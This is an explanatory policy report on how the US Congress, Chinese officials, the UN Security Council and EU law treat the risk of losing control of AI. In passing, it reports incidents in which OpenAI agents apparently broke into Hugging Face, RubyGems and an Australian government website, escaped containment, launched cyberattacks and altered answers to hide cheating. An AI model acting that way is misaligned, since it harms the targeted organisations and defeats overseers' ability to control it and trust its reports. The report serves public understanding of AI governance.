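Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026. Figueroa and Miranda's *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems* reported that the party had nominated Jeffries as speaker and chosen Lieu to chair its caucus. By then, the Associated Press had called 257 House seats for Democrats and 171 for Republicans, with seven undecided. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) projected that Democrats would hold at least 54 Senate seats.

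AI had helped the new majority, though mostly through opposition to data centres. Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that voters passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting their construction. She also cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People may have voted against data centres because of electricity bills, noise or farmland, so the votes are weaker evidence than the poll that the public fears losing control of AI.

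Within three weeks Democratic senators were arguing about which committee should write the rules. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had not yet endorsed a candidate for majority leader, wrote to both contenders, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, proposing a select committee on AI. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, three years after Schumer's forums. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Van Hollen supported the idea. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics, and Sanders did not immediately endorse it. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

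Hickenlooper had a point, because AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and the committees responsible for those rarely act together. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, supported a committee drawn from both chambers because of the danger of automated AI research. But committee chairs protect their jurisdiction, and a select committee often cannot send a bill to the floor. The House China committee, which asked the best questions of 2025, lacks that power.

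Cruz ended on a more conciliatory note, saying he hoped that in the next Congress people would see "Republicans and Democrats finding common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". The statement commits him to little, and he was about to lose his chairmanship, probably to Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The new Democratic majority will still need support from him or other Republicans like him, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

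Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December. Only the president can formally declare one, and no vote followed. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes his warning that "AI could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity". He acknowledged that he was no expert and relied on people who were, including Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction within decades at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yoshua Bengio. He said he would "rather be safe than sorry" even if their fears proved misplaced.

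The evidence Sanders offered for urgency was less clear-cut. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists disruptions to air travel, banking and email, an outage at the National Security Agency and a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. People carry out those attacks, and an outage can have many causes. Only one item on the list, an OpenAI agent that Sanders said had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, directly concerned the danger he was warning about.

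Sanders's bill had not moved since September, when it went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and the kill-switch bill had not become law. Hawley's liability proposal and the Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar bill were still only announcements at the height of the autumn debate, and the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses, and Sanders intends to reintroduce his. According to the Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), Cantwell is likely to take over the Commerce Committee, and she would then decide whether his bill gets a vote. Sanders will probably chair the health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI whatever happens to the bill.

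Schumer's spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". The national security part could cover loss of control. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is in line to lead the House science committee, told FedScoop that AI was one of her three priorities, along with quantum technology and fusion, but that politics might make AI legislation harder (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*). In late November, members announced investigations into other subjects, demanding answers about Google's treatment of schools, the Homeland Security Department's surveillance contractors and the Nvidia chips that reached China (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Jeffries, who had promised in September that AI would be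 a priority, named an immigration bill as one of the first he would bring to the floor.

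## What do Chinese officials say about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials had been writing about AI escaping human control for three years when Ruben Gallego asked in September 2026 why Beijing would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. They sometimes wrote about it more plainly than American officials did. They also insisted, often in the same documents, that China must develop AI quickly and that American export controls were unfair, so foreign readers disagree about how seriously to take the warning.

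### The official texts

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), about two weeks before China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. In the official English version, the ministry asks research and development bodies to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase appears in a paragraph on testing, accurate data and explainable models, and the ministry did not describe how people might lose control.

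TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is much more explicit. TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, under the Cyberspace Administration, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator. The committee's own English version describes a risk of AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". Apart from self-awareness, which loss of control does not require, the list is close to what Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had told the US Senate a year earlier. The framework lists this risk last, after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and having children.

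TC260 published a revised framework on 15 September 2025. In a new passage, translated by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, the committee wrote that it could not rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might end up "vying with humanity for control". Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, point to a new appendix that begins with loss of control. The appendix's first principle is that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". The committee also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 had issued a third version by 23 September 2026, according to the archive of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes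 AI safety.

Xi has been less specific. In April 2025 he led the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, in its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarised his speech in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by Ben Murphy for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but the summary does not name the risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the five-year plan of March 2026 uses language that closely mirrors his.

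At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the Communist Party's seven top leaders, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people neglect, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that drivers can't accelerate with confidence without them (quoted in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*).

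### What "control" means in translation

Tsinghua University CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese of "loss of control" (*shikong*) as applied to AI. According to the paper, the word in ordinary use can mean that a machine no longer follows its rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it. Only the second meaning is close to the one Bengio's experts used.

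TC260 also uses "loss of control" loosely. Besides the passage on AI seizing control, its 2024 framework mentions loss of control "caused by improper use or external attacks", which is an ordinary failure or a hack. The 2025 version warns of "loss of control over knowledge" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee means that terrorists could learn how to make these weapons, which is a risk of misuse.

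The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. Xi wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", but in the same speech he called for "autonomously controllable" chips and software, meaning technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* infers that a senior official is concerned about loss of control because his essay repeats the "safe, reliable and controllable" slogan, but this is weak evidence. The passages on self-replication and seizing control are much stronger evidence because they are hard to read any other way.

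### Development and the chip dispute

Chinese officials usually pair warnings about losing control of AI with calls to develop it. The 2023 initiative calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", and the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. Most of Xi's Politburo speech was about research, data, talent and mastering advanced chips. The 2026 plan promises "orderly" AI, but its central programme aims to bring AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Ding's comparison with brakes fits this policy, since good brakes let a driver go faster.

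The same documents describe American export controls as a danger. The foreign ministry opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. TC260 went further and listed other countries' export restrictions among AI's inherent safety risks, alongside hacking and unreliable output. A Chinese negotiator who answers an American question about runaway AI by complaining about chip restrictions is still talking about AI safety by his own government's definitions. By late October 2026, China had new AI export controls of its own, which made the complaint less consistent.

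Xi makes the same argument on behalf of poorer countries. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and said it should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). He encouraged countries to use open-source AI, which Chinese companies supply in large quantities.

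### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning?

On the sceptical reading, Chinese officials' warnings about losing control of AI are easy to make and serve China's interests. They present China as the responsible power while Washington rejects global governance, give developing countries a reason to support rules made at the United Nations, and make chip controls look like an obstacle to safety. The best evidence for this reading comes from the first talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, held privately in Switzerland in 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who were there, that the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese "naturally" see any American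 proposal for limits as a trap.

The four witnesses may all have been American, and the talks took place before TC260 published its first framework. The Chinese delegates could also have believed in the danger but refused to discuss it with a government that was cutting off China's supply of chips.

Domestic evidence better supports the other reading. Sheehan and Singer judge that TC260 wrote the 2025 framework mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. The regulator released it at a national cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI. A draft list of technical standards followed the first framework within four months, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. The party also has its own reason to worry, which answers Gallego's question better than any diplomatic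 text does. An AI system that escapes human control would escape the party's control as well.

Some well-connected people in Beijing have warned about losing control of AI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network formed in 2025, includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their influence is uncertain. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that much of the academic debate has had little effect on policy, and that a new international organisation will replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety.

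Officials have also acted, though mostly on more immediate risks. After OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Britain's AI Security Institute tested, became popular in China, several agencies issued warnings and assessed the cloud services that hosted it. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). A later TC260 report on agents is mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but the committee also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). These measures would also guard against a misaligned agent, whether or not the committee intended them to.

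None of the frameworks is binding. Sheehan and Singer note that China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. One state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could bring loss of control but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). That judgement is defensible and close to what Bengio's experts concluded in February 2026, but it does not suggest alarm.

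Chinese companies have done more to prevent misuse of AI than to prevent loss of control. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, limits on the hacking ability of another model, Kimi, and a new safety department at ByteDance. Its tests of frontier models in May had shown that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia AI wants China and the West to cooperate on safety, which gives it some incentive to highlight encouraging signs, so its finding of stagnation is more credible.

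Open-source models are the hardest test of whether Beijing is sincere about the risk of losing control of AI. A circuit breaker can't stop copies of a model that other people run themselves. In the 2025 framework, TC260 acknowledged that criminals could adapt open-source models, but it proposed only better assessment of the flaws these models pass on. If Chinese officials expected an AI to compete with humanity for control soon, they would have to say which models are too dangerous to publish. Xi was still promoting open release in the summer of 2026.

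Sheehan and Singer conclude that China weighs development more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice, and its record since then mostly supports them. But a regulator keeps mentioning loss of control in guidance for its own bureaucracy, which diplomacy alone does not explain. The technical experts who draft these texts probably do worry about it. It is harder to tell whether Xi does, and other officials' speeches are little help because they are expected to repeat his phrases.

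### The nuclear understanding of 2024

The Swiss talks helped to prepare only one agreement, which was about nuclear weapons. When Xi and Biden met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the published wording is narrower and leaves room for AI in early warning or planning. The two presidents created no means of checking compliance.

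Sullivan called the understanding "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. But it was a commitment to human control of weapons and did not address the risk of losing control of AI. Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the Chinese and American governments, and before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 American officials were exploring an emergency channel for AI. Concordia AI reported the launch of a dialogue on 22 May. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had established a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. It said they would also set up a "bilateral communication channel"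 for incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel but kept saying "artificial intelligence", adding that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and in the same answer asked for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which Trump rejects. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said future talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent's remark put loss of control on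 the agenda more clearly than any of Trump's domestic orders had.

*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) noted that the White House did not say when the planned channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

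Triolo's first condition is a serious obstacle. OpenAI itself was slow to recognise its agents' attack in July, so Washington could not have warned Beijing promptly if the target had been Chinese. Another problem, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, is that on both sides the officials who know how to test models are often not the ones with authority.

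In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik). He described the dialogue as new, though Concordia AI had reported its launch six months earlier.

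Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents his account alongside Xinhua's, in which Xi asked both countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, with no mention of weapons. Bessent was describing limits on the use of force, while Xi was repeating a general principle from 2023 that might cover loss of control. Bessent's phrase "always be involved" also goes beyond what the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires, though he may have been speaking loosely. Neither government is known to have published a joint text.

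Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). At the regional summit the same day, Trump told leaders that AI had "some bad elements" but that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it.

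Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round had taken place or that the channel was open. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

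## What has the United Nations done with the warning?

By September 2026, when China's foreign ministry asked for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, diplomats in New York had been hearing warnings about the technology for more than three years. Two UN bodies deal with the subject. The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security. Its decisions can bind every country, but they need nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. The General Assembly includes all 193 member states and none of them has a veto there, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations.

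The Security Council held high-level meetings on AI in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. It is not known to have taken any decision about the risk of losing control of AI. The General Assembly has created a scientific panel and an annual forum for governments.

### The first debate, July 2023

On 18 July 2023, a week before Bengio, Russell and Amodei spoke to the US Senate, Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told members that AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" (UN Security Council, *9381st meeting*, 2023). He welcomed calls for a new UN body to monitor AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one model. But the only deadline he gave governments was 2026, for concluding a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control.

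Two outside experts briefed the Council. Jack Clark of Anthropic named misuse and unpredictability as the main threats. He compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion, and thought governments should learn to test models before drawing up grand plans to regulate them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was more alarmed. He said both present and future AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He suggested the Council set up a working group on AI.

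Of the first four governments to speak, only Mozambique said that AI might escape control. Its deputy foreign minister warned that the technology was advancing so fast that it "may no longer be safely controllable" and that some models already exceeded their creators' understanding. The British, Japanese and Emirati ministers were more concerned about risks such as disinformation, terrorism, bias and military use. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, stressed misuse by terrorists. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that he also said AI should not become a "runaway horse", and that the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Russia rejected supranational bodies for controlling AI and seemed to fear that Western powers would run them, according to The Millennium Project's *UN Security Council meeting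 on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*.

Mozambique also said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor it. But the UN had no scientific body responsible for judging such evidence.

### LeCun's reassurance, December 2024

The United States convened the next formal meeting on 19 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The briefers were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University. LeCun told the Council there was no evidence that current forms of AI presented "any existential risk", according to the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, probably within a decade or two, but said these systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control"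 because guardrails would shape their behaviour as unbreakable laws would shape a person's.

LeCun did not explain how engineers would build such guardrails, which is Bengio's main disagreement with him. His claim that existing systems "cannot really reason or plan" dated quickly, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face nineteen months later did a good deal of both. His judgement that the systems of 2024 posed no existential risk has held up much better. LeCun also had a commercial interest in asking governments not to obstruct open-source AI, because Meta gave its models away.

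Li asked for public investment in AI and an international research institute. The risks she named were bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems. Guterres said humans "must always retain control", but he was talking about who decides to use force. Digital Watch's summary, *9821st meeting*, describes Russian complaints that Western countries wanted to dominate AI governance, and a wider disagreement about which forum should handle it.

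### Bengio at the Council, September 2025

South Korea made AI the main event of its month as Council president, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate on 24 September 2025. Bengio, speaking by video link, gave the Council its fullest explanation so far of how people could lose control. He said AI might surpass most people at most intellectual tasks within five to ten years, while scientists still did not know how to build systems that would always follow instructions. If that continued, he said, AI might "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and governments should plan for this even if the probability was small. He also asked for research on verification, which governments had needed for nuclear weapons, because countries that distrust one another will not rely on an agreement they cannot check. These remarks come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial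 intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford, talked about making AI smaller, cheaper and useful in more languages.

Lee used the same language as Bengio when he warned that if AI "were to escape human control", the result would be a dystopia of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. People do all these things, so he was describing what would happen if AI spread without rules. Counting the speakers who mentioned AI escaping control would therefore overstate how many were worried about the danger Bengio described. Nataša Pirc Musar, Slovenia's president, is also hard to classify. She agreed with Guterres that AI was an existential threat, but she also called it "neither artificial nor intelligent" and was mainly worried about weapons without a conscience.

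Many other governments had more immediate concerns. According to the United Nations press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, Pakistan's defence minister described autonomous munitions in that year's conflict with India, Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat". In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Ma had asked for a consensus on global governance so that AI would be "for good and for all".

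Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and that the only way forward was resilience, by which he meant learning to use AI and embedding it safely in society. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected global governance of AI and included "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that he called dangers to progress. He was the only representative of a permanent member whom the summary quotes on existential risk.

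### After the break-ins, September 2026

France called the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. By then OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. While the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files.

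Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the members. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). This was much plainer than his answer to the Senate in 2023, when he twice failed to say what he feared. But he seems to have meant a gradual loss of control. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he worried AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people no longer understood or controlled. That is close to what Bengio's safety report calls passive loss of control, which is a different problem from an agent breaking out of a test. Altman also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and he recalled times when rival countries had cooperated over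 a powerful new technology (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

Amodei was more specific about what governments should do. He named two dangers, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons and models whose abilities outrun their developers' control. He asked governments to:

- ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- set common standards for testing models, for both misuse and loss of control;
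- improve the means of evaluating models and verifying what they can do;
- create an international system for reporting serious safety incidents.

He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but said the problem was bigger than any one company, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Most of his requests would require governments to learn more about the models before limiting development.

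Bengio was the harshest of the four. He said that the agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating, and that these "would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' claim that competition kept them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." OpenAI chose to pause that summer, which partly supports him, but its pauses lasted weeks. A company that stopped for a year might lose its place to a less careful one, so governments would have to restrain all the companies. Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

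He also told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". Seven months earlier, the report he chaired had found no immediate risk of loss of control from current systems. Both statements can be true, because the dangers he listed included cyberattacks that had already happened. In response to the suspicion that the companies' warnings were marketing, he pointed out that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That confirmation is strongest for the Hugging Face attack, which METR had examined. For several other incidents, the public depended on the companies' accounts.

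Delangue, who ran the company that had been attacked, was the least worried of the four about AI itself. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also told members that his company had needed a Chinese model for that defence. This example helped the Chinese delegation, which was promoting open-source models.

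### How the permanent members answered

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were warning "in stark terms" that governments could not rely on companies to prevent a disaster, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards. His own government, however, still let companies decide whether the AI Security Institute could test their models.

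Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, chaired the meeting. He compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the arrival of atomic power (Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*). Xinhua reported that he wanted AI's abilities to develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. That would mean slowing development whenever safety research fell behind, though he did not propose a pause.

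Kratsios rejected new global structures. He said that talks at the UN and elsewhere must not "drift towards global governance", and he wanted the UN to help governments share good practice and build their own expertise. Borenstein and Peltz reported that he called worries about controlling AI "not a reason to pause its further development". Xinhua's account and dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* instead connect that remark to the speed of AI's progress, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about loss of control. He said "superintelligence" throughout, although Trump did not order federal agencies to adopt the term until six days later.

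China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries. Alexander Lepkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that the most important way to reduce the risks was to ensure human control over what AI does, and that each state should decide on such controls for itself.

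| Permanent member | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Existential risks" are a fixation that endangers progress; no centralised control | No pause and no global governance; share good practice |
| Britain | Superintelligence is on the horizon; the answer is "resilience" | Companies cannot be left to prevent disaster; common safety standards |
| France | AI should serve peace and the common good | Development must not outrun control; international rules |
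| China | Consensus on inclusive global governance | Stronger regulation and emergency response; no "digital hegemony" |
| Russia | Jobs and the gap between rich and poor countries | Human control, which each state decides for itself |

The summer's incidents probably explain much of the change, particularly in Britain and France, but they did not bring agreement on what to do. The Council is not known to have adopted a resolution or a joint statement after the meeting.

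### What the General Assembly created

In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States (78/265) and one led by China (78/311). Guterres told the Council that they promoted global cooperation and "capacity-building", the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills and equipment. Such resolutions suited both sponsors, since each wanted to be seen as a source of technology for the rest of the world.

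That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which Guterres called the first universally endorsed framework on AI governance. They committed to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among governments. Guterres had earlier appointed an advisory body to work out what the UN should do. Its 39 members came from governments, companies and universities, according to the Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

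The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The resolution is not binding, and BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* predicted that arguments between supporters and sceptics of central governance would sharpen once the new bodies needed funding. Diplomats launched the Dialogue in New York the day after the Council debate that Lee chaired.

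The panel could supply what Mozambique's proposal lacked, a body with the authority to tell governments whether credible evidence of an existential risk exists. Bengio is one of its two chairs, so a sceptic might say its leadership had already made up its mind. His record with the *International AI Safety Report* is some reassurance, because that report describes expert disagreement fully and recommends no policy. A greater weakness is that companies hold much of the important evidence, as the summer of 2026 showed, and a non-binding resolution cannot oblige them to hand over their test records.

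### Control of weapons, again

The Assembly has addressed military AI separately. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution that South Korea and the Netherlands had proposed on AI in the military domain. Guterres followed it with a report that recommended a dedicated process among states. The Assembly has also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command.

Guterres told the Council in 2025 that "human control and judgement must be preserved in every use of force", and that people, not machines, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons until governments eliminated them. The day before the 2026 meeting, he warned of "killer robots". Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the Assembly the same week that people needed to secure control over machines soon, because AI could increasingly determine what happens on battlefields (The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders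 Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026)).

These demands are serious, but governments could meet them all and still face an AI that nobody could shut down. The UN's vocabulary makes this easy to miss. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) argues that the Council's debates help form customary international law, the rules that become binding because states consistently follow them and accept them as law. One of its examples is "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats repeat in debate after debate. If that phrase becomes law, the law will be about weapons. Diplomats have described loss of control far less consistently, so a similar rule about it is much further away.

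### Should the Security Council deal with it?

A European diplomat told Reuters before the 2026 meeting that AI losing control in ways that affect international security was "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", and asked whether algorithms interacting with one another might one day trigger a war. Bengio told members that the threat did not respect borders and that no country could contain it alone. Unlike a summit, the Council can order sanctions or authorise force once its members decide, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that a situation threatens the peace. In principle, they could decide this about an AI system outside anyone's control, whichever country it came from.

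The NYU researchers found that the Council has hardly begun to work out how Article 39 applies to AI. Its members are used to threats they can trace to a known actor. In the July break-in, by contrast, Hugging Face learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. If OpenAI had stayed silent, members of the Council might have ended up suspecting one another.

The veto is an even greater obstacle, because the companies most likely to build a dangerous system are in the United States and China, and either government can block any binding decision. Kratsios opposed one on the grounds that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". This is a fair warning to diplomats who have never tested a model, and national institutes are better equipped to test them. But the American testing institute has a small budget, and the incident reports Amodei asked for are one way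 governments could gain the understanding Kratsios says they lack.

Russia's mission argued that Western countries dominate the Council and would try to impose a self-serving approach to AI on everyone else, at the expense of more inclusive forums, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. This is a weak argument against binding rules, because Russia can veto any it dislikes. It is a stronger argument about who chooses the subject and the speakers, since Britain, the United States, South Korea and France convened the four meetings, and three of the four briefers in 2026 ran American companies.

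Some governments have looked for steps too modest to provoke a veto. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a statement by four countries that made it possible for the Council to recognise AI as an issue without claiming any role in governing it. The NYU researchers thought the permanent members would not currently agree to a new subsidiary body on AI, roughly what Zeng had asked for in 2023. They recommended regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing experts. They also expected members to find it easier to begin with AI as a tool for peacekeeping and conflict prevention. The Council held an informal meeting on that subject on 2 September 2026, three weeks before Altman and Amodei arrived.

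## Where has loss of control been written into law?

When the Security Council discussed the loss of human control over AI in September 2026, the European Union and California already had laws in force that named this danger. New York had passed one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, while members of Congress had only introduced bills. Legislators who write a statute must settle questions that diplomats can leave open, such as which events count as a loss of control, who has to respond and what a company pays if it doesn't. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what they took seriously than their speeches are. But drafters copy from one another, so a phrase that appears in four texts may reflect only the views of whoever wrote the first.

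### The European Union's recital and code

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, copies a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, listing "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. It also lists the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. A recital explains why legislators passed a law and helps courts interpret it, but it imposes no duty. Article 55, which is binding, requires companies that put the most capable models on the European market to test them, reduce their "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on health, safety and society but does not mention control.

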